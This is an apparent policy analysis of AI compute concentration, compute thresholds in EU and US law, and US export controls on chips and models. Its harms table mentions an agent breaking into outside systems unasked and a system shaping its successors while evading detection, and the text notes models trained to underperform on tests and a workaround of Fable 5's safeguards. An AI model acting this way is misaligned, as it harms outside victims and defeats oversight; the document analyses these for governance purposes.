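No company is close to having most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents for the five leading developers. OpenAI had 28% of that total, Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 19%, Meta 16% and SpaceXAI 10%. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute, which would mean the five together had between 35% and 53%.

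These figures are nearly a year old, and they describe who uses the chips rather than who owns them. In principle, the owners are a further check. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware, and if a company tried to use rented chips against the public, the owner could switch them off. This check fails if the owner is part of the plan, and it doesn't apply to a company that owns its data centres.

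Companies with equal numbers of chips could also get increasingly different results from them. If one developer's internal models became much better at AI research, its chips would produce far more work. This advantage would be greatest while nobody else could build or steal such a model. That may not be long, since the Financial Times reported in December that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models remain vulnerable to state-backed hackers. Anthropic replied that the assessments came from RAND, which had no access to its systems.

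Some abuses of power don't need a frontier fleet. A government that already controls the police and the telephone network may want only to read its citizens' messages. Suppose 10 million people each write 1,000 tokens (about 750 words) a day, or 10 billion tokens in total. By the earlier fleet calculation, 1,000 chips can generate 22 billion tokens a day, so about 450 chips could produce as much text as the whole population writes. Reading takes less computing time than writing, and a smaller model could do most of it, so the real number would be lower. Most governments could afford that today, and they could use an open model whose developer couldn't refuse them, so a rule for the largest developers wouldn't prevent it.

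No one is known to have taken over a country with the help of AI, so the argument about coups rests on theory. It would be a warning sign if the best private model got further ahead of its nearest rival, or if more of a government's essential functions, particularly in the armed forces, came to depend on one supplier's models. At present, only the companies know how far ahead in time the best private model is. If that lead and the government's dependence both stayed small, the risk of a single company or faction taking control would seem less pressing.

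The table gives the answers as the evidence stands in December 2026.

| Harm | Ability per copy | Number of copies | Lead over defenders | Inputs outside AI | System needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins through known flaws | Modest | More copies reach more victims | Not needed, because victims are slow to install fixes | Few | Cheap |
| Attacks through new flaws | Probably high for the discovery, much lower once details are public | Helps with the search | Decisive | Skill in tailoring the attack | Probably frontier at first, then cheap |
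| Engineered virus | Uncertain | One is enough | Attackers may start ahead, because vaccines take so long | Laboratory skill, materials and equipment | Probably cheap, but trials are too small to be sure |
| Agent that breaks into outside systems unasked | High in the known case | More runs bring more accidents | Affects how long it survives | Internet access and poor supervision | Frontier so far, with too few cases to rule out cheap agents |
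| System that shapes its own successors | Very high | Many | Helps it avoid detection | A role in a frontier training run | Largest |
| Takeover of a country | High enough to replace officials | Very many | Exclusive access is decisive | Control of institutions or armed forces | Largest, with no observed case |
| Mass surveillance by a government | Modest | Hundreds of chips for 10 million people | Not needed | Access to private messages, and police | Affordable to most governments |

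## What training-compute thresholds in law track

Several of these harms require only a cheap model, but the main laws on advanced AI apply mostly to models trained with unusually large amounts of compute. The European Union, California and New York each set the threshold at a fixed number of operations. As training runs grow, a fixed threshold no longer singles out the largest systems, and as capabilities get cheaper, more of the models that have them fall below it.

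### The rules at the end of 2026

| Law | Line, in training operations | Main duties above the line | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue also publish a safety framework and summarise the risks of internal use | Since January 2026 |
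| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | 10²⁶, with the same revenue test for large developers | Large developers publish and follow a safety framework, and report safety incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 |

Grok 4's training run, the largest known, used about fifty times the compute of the EU's threshold and five times that of the American one. The US federal government no longer has a threshold in force because President Trump revoked the executive order that had set one. It now relies on a voluntary review of new models.

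The EU's AI Act uses training compute as a proxy for "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a general-purpose model has them once its training passes 10²⁵ operations. A provider can contest this by showing that its model's capabilities don't pose a systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that only one of the criteria for designation concerns compute. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein model that took about 10²⁴ operations to train.

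Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

The Commission doesn't seem to have changed its threshold. The Act tells it to update the number as technology develops, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that there is no automatic formula. In February 2026 the Commission made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). It gave lower priority to work on the other criteria for systemic risk, which could cover a small but dangerous model. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in April the Commission still hadn't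 committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had asked for one. Ansari still listed the threshold as 10²⁵ in September.

### Counting the operations

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, give a simple formula for estimating training compute:

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, running the model takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with 400 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 3.6×10²⁵ operations, which is well over the EU's threshold but about a third of California's.

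A regulator can check the result against a second estimate, based on how many chips the developer used, for how long and how efficiently. The two methods usually agree to within a factor of two. An error of that size makes no difference for Grok 4, but it could change whether a model near the threshold has to comply.

The EU counts compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data toward its threshold. This makes little difference to distillation, which needs so little compute. To distill DeepSeek's R1 into a student with 32 billion parameters, a developer needs about 4 billion tokens of R1's output. Generating them takes about 3×10²⁰ operations, and training the student on them once takes about 8×10²⁰. The total is roughly a ten-thousandth of the EU's threshold, in addition to the compute used for the student's original training.

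New York's legislature tried to cover distilled models. The RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of compute, and to any model distilled from one of these for more than $5 million. The governor signed it in December on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. The March 2026 amendment brought the definitions close to California's, which have no separate test for distilled models, so it appears to have removed the distillation clause.

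Even the original clause would have covered only expensive distillation. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent and performs about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, training the R1 student would cost about $1,300. The law would have applied only if a developer spent almost 4,000 times as much.

### How a fixed line drifts

Suppose a capability takes *R* operations to train today, the legal line is at *T*, and efficiency improves by a factor of *a* each year. After *t* years the capability takes *R*/*a*ᵗ operations. It reaches the line when

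*t* = log(*R*/*T*) / log(*a*).

The table applies this to the range of estimates for the yearly gain.

| Yearly efficiency gain | From 10²⁶ operations to the EU's line | From Grok 4's total to California's line |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | 5.1 years | 3.6 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 1.5 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 8 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 5 months |

At Scher's median catch-up rate, the training compute that followers need to match a given capability falls 16-fold a year. A capability that needs 10²⁶ operations would therefore fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in ten months.

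Growing budgets, by contrast, push ordinary models over the threshold. A developer whose runs take 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, will cross it in about 17 months if its training compute grows fivefold a year, though it may be no closer to the frontier than before. Even a developer with a constant budget would get ten times as many operations for its money after about six years, if chips keep improving by 49% a year.

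Over time, models just above a fixed compute threshold become more ordinary, and models just below it become more capable. This has already happened with the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took 2.1×10²⁵ operations, about twice the threshold. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a far more capable open-weight model released in September 2025, took about 3.8×10²⁴, well under half the threshold.

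### Lines that move

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a relative threshold that rises over time so that it covers only a small number of frontier systems. One version would set the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run to date, currently about 5×10²⁵ operations.

This loses track of a fixed capability even faster than a line that stays still, because the line rises while the capability gets cheaper. If the largest run grows by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that takes as much compute as today's largest run falls below the relative line after

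*t* = log(10) / log(*a* × *g*).

With fivefold growth in the largest run and a threefold efficiency gain, that takes ten months. With a tenfold gain, it takes seven.

Erben and colleagues also see practical problems. A developer may not know its competitors' largest run, so it can't be sure in advance whether the law will apply to its own. A leading company could also time its announcements to raise or lower the threshold for everyone else.

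To track a fixed capability, a compute threshold would have to fall as fast as efficiency improves. If efficiency tripled each year, a threshold that began at 10²⁶ operations would reach 10²⁵ after 2.1 years and 10²³ after 6.3. In mid-2025, Epoch AI knew of two models that had probably passed 10²⁶ operations and 33 that had probably passed 10²⁵. Its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 that had probably passed 10²³. A falling threshold would therefore soon apply to hundreds of developers, including some with few resources. It would also cover old, inefficient models that used a lot of compute without gaining that capability, unless the law exempted models trained before a certain date.

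*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, discusses a version of this that works like an inflation adjustment. The law would state the threshold in "effective compute", such as 10²⁶ operations at 2023 levels of efficiency, and regulators would convert it each year. But there is no agreed way to measure efficiency. At the lowest rate of efficiency growth in the table, the threshold after three years would be 2.6×10²⁵ operations, which would cover only large developers. At the highest rate, it would be about 5×10²⁰, which would cover models that cost less than $1,000 to train.

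Lawmakers could also set a threshold in dollars. The California bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, required a training cost above $100 million as well as 10²⁶ operations. A fixed sum covers fewer ordinary models over time than a fixed number of operations, because chips do more work per dollar each year. For the same reason, a given capability falls below a fixed sum sooner. If training efficiency triples each year and chips improve by 49% a year, a capability that costs $1 billion to train would cost less than $100 million in about a year and a half.

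### How many models each line covers

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models will exceed fixed and relative training-compute thresholds. They projected developers' total AI compute, which grew about fourfold a year in the median projection, and assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go to training released models. They divided that training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, and ran the simulation 1,000 times. The table gives their median forecasts with 90% ranges.

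| Year | Total above 10²⁵ by year's end | Total above 10²⁶ by year's end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) | 14 (7 to 25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) | 15 (6 to 29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) | 16 (7 to 31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | 15 (7 to 35) |

A relative threshold would give a regulator about the same number of new models to examine every year, while under a fixed threshold that number keeps growing.

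Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it twice a year, so that it covers roughly the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Under Kumar and Manning's median estimate, the higher threshold would reduce the number of models covered at the end of 2026 from 77 to 24. But it would cover 81 by the end of 2028, so a single increase would delay reaching about the same number of models by only about two years.

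This is more urgent because the EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when its enforcement powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If all 77 models needed a full evaluation, there would be more than two per staff member. The workload could be smaller, because some models are never offered in the EU and others may not count as general-purpose. It could also be larger if companies that modify an existing model have to comply.

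The forecast has held up reasonably well so far. Epoch AI counted 33 models above 10²⁵ in mid-2025, and another 22 that might have been, which fits the median forecast of 45 by that December. Epoch AI forecast about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24. Both forecasts use Epoch AI's data, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent forecasts would be. Erben and colleagues' projections for 10²⁵ were far less certain, ranging from 25 to 2,007 models across dates up to August 2026.

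These forecasts are hard to check against the number of models at the end of 2026 because outside estimates of training compute are rough. Epoch AI rated only 9 of its 33 estimates as high-precision and inferred many of the others from test scores, with an average error of about 2.2-fold. An outside regulator who did the same would be estimating compute from capability, which is circular because compute was meant to be a proxy for capability.

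### A cheap first filter

Kumar and Manning cite Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who see the compute threshold as an initial filter that picks out models for closer examination. The Institute for Law and AI's article also treats it this way. Supporters of compute thresholds mostly don't claim that the number of operations used in training measures how dangerous a model is.

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can plan its security and warn the regulator before training starts. Erben and colleagues think developers usually know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run that it will exceed the threshold. Compute is also hard to reduce without making the model worse, and most universities and small companies can't afford enough of it to fall under the rules.

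Testing a model's capabilities happens later and costs more than measuring its training compute. Different evaluators can get different results, and a developer could train a model to do badly on a test so that the law doesn't cover it. It is also much harder to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability than to show that it has one. Some abilities appear suddenly as models grow. Early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, but performance rose sharply at about 2×10²² training operations. A regulator that only tested for known dangers might miss a new one, while with a compute threshold it would at least know which models to examine.

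The computer scientist Sara Hooker considers such thresholds shortsighted. As Ansari summarises her argument, the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and more compute doesn't always mean more risk. She also objects that thresholds ignore what people do with a model after training. *The LLM Mirage* similarly argues that AI security policy in general is motivated by a system's effects but triggered by the resources that went into it.

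This is a strong argument against treating 10²⁵ operations as a measure of risk. It is a weaker argument against using the threshold to find new frontier models, because developers still build them with very large training runs. A threshold that catches too many models mainly wastes people's time, since testing can clear the harmless ones, but a dangerous model that falls below it may get no examination.

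The EU can accept a provider's objection when the compute threshold wrongly covers a model, and it can designate a smaller model that the threshold wrongly leaves out. In California, by contrast, only the legislature can change the definitions, though the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes every year from 2027.

### Gains made outside the base model

A model's developer can't count operations that other people will use later. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, call the resulting improvements "non-model gains". They describe three kinds:

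- **Inference gain** comes from using more compute when the model runs. A Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters matched a larger OpenAI reasoning model, o3-mini, with a new method of this kind.
- **Systems gain** comes from the tools and software around a model. Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and it found a previously unknown software flaw.
- **Asset gain** comes from combining a model with something its developer doesn't have, such as classified data on software flaws or dangerous viruses.

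These gains can be large compared with the distance between legal thresholds. The Institute for Law and AI's article reports that many improvements made after pre-training raise performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. A model trained with 8×10²⁴ operations is below the EU's threshold, but with a twentyfold gain it would perform like one trained with 1.6×10²⁶, which is above California's. If users make the improvement after release, the developer's compute total doesn't change.

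Goemans and colleagues worry that developers can't anticipate everything people will build around their models, so tests before release will miss some of the danger. They suggest that testers ask what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, instead of looking for the most it could ever do. They also want developers to retest released models when people discover better ways to use them.

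One objection is that the base model still limits what anyone can build on it, since many of the most impressive examples used frontier models. Goemans and colleagues accept that model-level rules remain necessary, but reply that cheap improvements let more people reach a dangerous level even if the frontier doesn't advance. The ARTEX hacking tool is evidence for their view, and no threshold on training compute would have covered it.

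Improvements that take the developer little compute can also weaken a threshold. In 2025, Erben and colleagues warned that compute thresholds would stop working if developers kept reusing the same base model and improving it this way through post-training. They saw no sign of this at the time. GLM-5.3 may be a sign of it, since it kept GLM-5.2's base model, but Z.ai hasn't said how much compute the extra training took.

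### Other ways to decide who must comply

A law could count a model's users. The EU's criteria for designation already include reach, and the Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users there. User numbers are a good guide to how many people a fault in a popular service would affect, but they don't cover the two cases that worry people most. A model used only inside a laboratory has no customers, and nobody can count the users of a model that people have downloaded.

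A threshold on inference compute would also cover internal use. Suppose it were set at 10²⁶ operations a year. At the chip speed in the earlier fleet calculation, a company with a million chips would reach it in 12 days, while someone with eight chips would need about 4,000 years. An inference threshold would therefore track the largest deployments very closely but do nothing about cheap copies.

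A limit on inference would also be harder to enforce than a limit on training. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that the technology for 15 of them is already in commercial use. None was adequate against a state-level organisation running its own models. Goemans and colleagues add that monitoring customers' computing could violate their privacy, and that a cloud company may not be able to tell a dangerous job from an ordinary one by compute use alone.

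Rules could apply to companies instead of models, an approach that Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan discuss in a 2025 Carnegie Endowment report. Goemans and colleagues call this approach entity governance. It covers how a company makes decisions, who is responsible for safety, and whether employees can report problems. Stricter versions would require companies to register or get permission to operate.

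A rule for the whole company fits the danger inside a laboratory better than a threshold for each model does. It could cover the experiments and unreleased models that took up most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and it would avoid arguments about whether an updated model counts as a new one. But it does little about open-weight models once they are public, and requiring permission could protect established companies from competition.

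California's $500 million revenue test exempts small businesses from the heavier duties, but it also exempts a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell yet. A test based on research spending would cover that laboratory. Neither test would cover a small developer that distills a frontier model for a few thousand dollars.

Of these alternatives, only capability tests can follow a dangerous ability as it gets cheaper, and whether they do depends on how the law defines the ability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. That would include the leading open-weight models, which mostly trail by less than a year, no matter how little compute was used to train them. But because the definition is relative, once the best systems were more than a year ahead of Claude Mythos Preview in general ability,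 a new model at its level would no longer count, even if it could build the same attacks.

A fixed standard, such as the ability to build a working browser exploit without help, wouldn't expire in this way, but somebody would have to test small models as well as large ones. Lower compute thresholds for particular fields could help choose which small models to test. The revoked US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. ESM3 would have been above it, but AlphaFold 2, trained with about 3×10²¹ operations, would have been far below.

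A regulator can limit its testing to the strongest few open-weight models of each size, which it can download on the day of release without the developer's permission. AISI needed to test only two open models in its July study of hacking to estimate how far they trailed the frontier. Closed models below the compute threshold would be harder to find, because their developers have no duty to disclose what the models can do.

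## What export controls on chips and models track

A compute threshold determines which developers must test and report on their models, while an export control can stop a foreign developer or customer from getting the chips or the model. Since January 2025 the United States has tried to control the chips that train and run models, the weights of finished models, and foreigners' access to models that stay on an American company's servers. As of December 2026, only the chip controls are still in force.

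### What China may buy

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of advanced chips. It rates chips partly by total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. A chip that does 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000.

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that it would refuse licences to sell such chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review on 15 January for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X meet both limits. The TPP limit matters most for training and the bandwidth limit for inference. BIS still presumes that it will refuse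 licences for faster chips.

The exporter also has to meet several conditions:

- Its total shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States.
- Sales to China can't delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need.
- An independent US laboratory has to test samples of the chips before export.
- The buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

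Only the first condition caps the quantity. That cap depends on US sales of the same chip, so it stops rising once American customers move on to newer chips.

In July, a US commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August. The US apparently allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

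The trade then grew quickly, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its latest quarter, as Betz (2026) reports in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*. On 17 November, however, the company said it was no longer shipping them. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the sales had gone through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. Nvidia made the decision to halt, and the January licensing policy seems to remain in force.

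### Renting chips abroad

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, recounts that BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export. Chinese companies could therefore use chips they couldn't lawfully import by renting them in other countries.

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit authority over this kind of access. The bill was still pending in Congress on 30 June 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). If it hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

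BIS has since issued a regulation that addresses part of the same issue. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule, which took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Data centres already above that threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or risk losing future supplies.

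The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes its stated aim, which is to hinder companies from countries of concern in using American chips to "train advanced SI models". (SI, for "super intelligence", is the administration's term for AI.)

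Twelve million TPP equals 750 chips at 16,000 TPP each. The table shows what a company could do with 750 chips at the speed assumed earlier for Grok 4's run.

| Training job | Operations | Time on 750 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Distilling R1 into the 32-billion-parameter student | 8×10²⁰ | Under an hour |
| A run the size of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's | 3.8×10²⁴ | 6 months |
| A run at the EU's threshold | 10²⁵ | 15 months |
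| A run the size of Grok 4's | 5×10²⁶ | 63 years |

By the earlier fleet calculation, the same 750 chips could run about 1,900 copies of a large model. The rule therefore limits frontier training on rented chips but still allows people to run many copies of an existing model on them.

### How much delay a chip control gains

A chip control makes each unit of compute more expensive for the country it targets, because buyers there have to use worse chips, pay smugglers or do without. Suppose a capability costs *P* to train today, its price falls *r*-fold a year, and a developer has a budget of *B*. The developer can afford it after ln(*P*/*B*)/ln(*r*) years. If a control multiplies the cost by *k*, the wait becomes ln(*kP*/*B*)/ln(*r*). Subtracting the first from the second gives

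delay = ln(*k*) / ln(*r*) years.

*P* and *B* cancel out, so the delay does not depend on how much the capability costs or how rich the developer is.

| Control multiplies the cost by | Price falls 3-fold a year | Price falls 10-fold a year | Price falls 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 4 | 15 months (1.3 years) | 7 months (0.6 years) | 4 months |
| 16 | 30 months | 14 months | 8 months |

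A control that raises the cost 16-fold instead of fourfold only doubles the delay, so governments gain less and less extra time from tightening controls. Better algorithms also shorten the delay from any given control.

Export controls on chips limit a rival's largest systems for as long as the controls hold. If a control makes compute four times as expensive, a country with a fixed budget can buy only a quarter as much as it otherwise could. It then has to make its training runs smaller, do fewer of them, or run fewer copies of its models. This is a lasting benefit to a government that mainly fears a rival state running large numbers of automated hackers or researchers, but a government that fears one particular capability gets only a delay of about a year.

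The formula assumes that prices fall equally fast on both sides, which isn't true if the performance limit on exported chips stays fixed. In the earlier example, better chips contributed a factor of about 1.5 to the threefold yearly gain, and better algorithms contributed a factor of two. A country that could only buy today's chips would get the twofold gain from algorithms, so a $100 million capability would take 6.6 years to reach $1 million there, instead of 4.2. The control would delay that price by 2.4 years even if it raised no prices on the first day. This is an upper estimate for China, which makes its own chips and can improve them.

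The formula also stops applying once somebody publishes the weights.

### What Chinese developers have managed

Supporters of chip controls claim more often that the controls slow China's AI development than that they prevent it. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington think tank, argues that controls done well "delay and degrade" China's ability to train and use frontier AI, and give the United States time to spread its own. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls probably limit Chinese companies' compute, but points out that DeepSeek still produced highly competitive open-weight models by using more efficient methods. Schiffer (2026), in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, concludes that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. All three views are consistent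 with RAND's finding that controls gain time.

Available figures put Grok 4's training compute at about 130 times that of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which came out only a couple of months later, and GPT-5's at about 26 times. Yet the best Chinese open models have recently trailed the frontier by only a few months. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) places Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published on 27 July, within one generation of the leading American models.

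That is roughly what the formula predicts if chip controls limit the size of training runs. But the compute gap isn't all due to the controls. American developers also have more money, and DeepSeek may have chosen to train small, efficient models anyway.

Running the formula backwards gives a rough limit on how much the controls have raised Chinese developers' costs. The controls can't have delayed these developers by more than their whole lag behind the Americans, unless the Chinese developers would otherwise have been ahead. For a lag of five months, *k* is at most 1.6 if prices fall threefold a year, 2.6 if they fall tenfold and 5.5 if they fall sixtyfold. The controls could have raised the price of compute by more than this if distillation has offset part of the increase.

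The H200 sales offer a better test of whether a shortage of chips is holding Chinese developers back. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips, about 5% of the capacity OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. That is enough to finish a training run the size of Grok 4's in about seven months. If the shortage is the constraint, the companies that received H200s should gain on the frontier in 2027 relative to Chinese companies that didn't.

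Smuggling could make the comparison unreliable. Johnson reports that US policymakers are scrutinising Megaspeed, a Chinese company that reportedly made deals worth $12 billion for Nvidia's chips, some of which may have ended up in China. The deals were worth five times the quarter's licensed sales to China, so if a fifth of the chips went there, they would be worth as much as those sales.

### The unenforced control on model weights

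The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, was the first attempt to control model weights themselves. It set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and created a category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to many countries.

The rule exempted open-weight models regardless of how much compute their developers had used. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, criticises the exemption because it limited the control to a narrow class of models and left out most open development. A licence requirement would have had little effect on weights already published, but the exemption also let developers avoid the control on a new model by publishing its weights.

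The control therefore covered frontier models and had almost no effect on the spread of cheap capability. Its threshold would also have drifted like California's, which uses the same number.

It was never tested in practice. The law firm Pillsbury recounts that on 13 May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would rescind and replace the rule. The administration also said it would not enforce the rule in the meantime, which left companies to judge how far to comply. Senator Elizabeth Warren later asked the head of Congress's audit office to determine whether the announcement was a rule that needed congressional review. BIS did not formally remove 4E091 until 19 November 2026, as part of the remote-access rule.

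### The June 2026 order on Claude

A year after abandoning the control on weights, the same administration imposed a much stricter control on two models. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary cooperation between AI developers and the government on releasing frontier models. Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

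Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. The company could not check every user's nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for all customers, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) traces the order to a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the letter didn't explain the government's concern in detail. It had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor flaws that were already public, and it said other publicly available models could find the same flaws without any workaround. Before the launch, outside testers and government bodies had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards without finding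 a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said this let it supply American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The same day, another developer said that, at the government's request, it was releasing its next models first to a small group of partners. Fable 5 remained unavailable until the government withdrew the whole directive on 30 June. Access began to return the next day, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026).

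Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, argues that the episode showed how hard such a restriction is to maintain while similar capabilities are available elsewhere. If Anthropic's account is right, the argument is convincing for the flaws in the demonstration, because other models could already find them. It is less convincing for the models' most advanced hacking abilities, which few competitors could match in June. Even for those abilities, the order would have gained limited time, because open models should match these two models between about October 2026 and January 2027 if they stay four to seven months behind on hacking.

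The order also failed to separate attackers from defenders because it sorted users by nationality, which is a poor guide to who will misuse a model. Under such a rule, a Canadian hospital's security team counts as a risk and an American criminal doesn't. The partial exemption of 26 June fitted the problem better because it selected users by what they do. A government could use that kind of access list to create an adaptation buffer, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, but it would have to prepare the list before the launch. In June, defenders of critical infrastructure lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks while officials worked out who should have it.

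### Is using a hosted model an export?

The withdrawal did not settle whether the Commerce Department had the power to issue the order. Export law clearly covers sending software or technical information abroad, but a customer who types a question into Claude gets only an answer, while the weights and code stay on the company's servers.

Lutnick's letter gives two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia.

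There are several objections to the government's position:

- BIS itself published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that remote use of software is not an export if the user doesn't receive the code or controlled technology. They were still on its website in June.
- Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act want to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that Congress doesn't think it already has that power.
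- The military-intelligence regulation names particular countries, but the order applied to every foreigner in the world.

The government's best argument is that a model that can find unknown flaws and write working attacks would be useful to a hostile intelligence service. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record supports this concern, but the concern doesn't mean the law lets officials cut off everyone else's access.

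Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce regularly uses letters of this type to stop American companies from selling chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The breadth of this letter was new. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority.

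The November rule on data centres avoids the question by requiring a licence for the chips, which are physical goods that export law has always covered. It narrows the old exemption for cloud computing, but Wiley doesn't think it overturns BIS's earlier position entirely. The government could still try to control access to a hosted model as it did in June, and a company would still have good grounds to challenge it.

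### Open weights and distillation

Controls on hosted models work only while the developer keeps the weights private. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risk from open-weight models if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

Most of the useful chokepoints for an open-weight model come before it is published. The developer needs chips to train the model, so limits on chips can delay it or make it smaller. The developer may also need a stronger model for it to learn from, and controls on hosted access could block that. After publication, the remaining chokepoint is the hardware that runs the model, which is weak because a few rented chips are enough.

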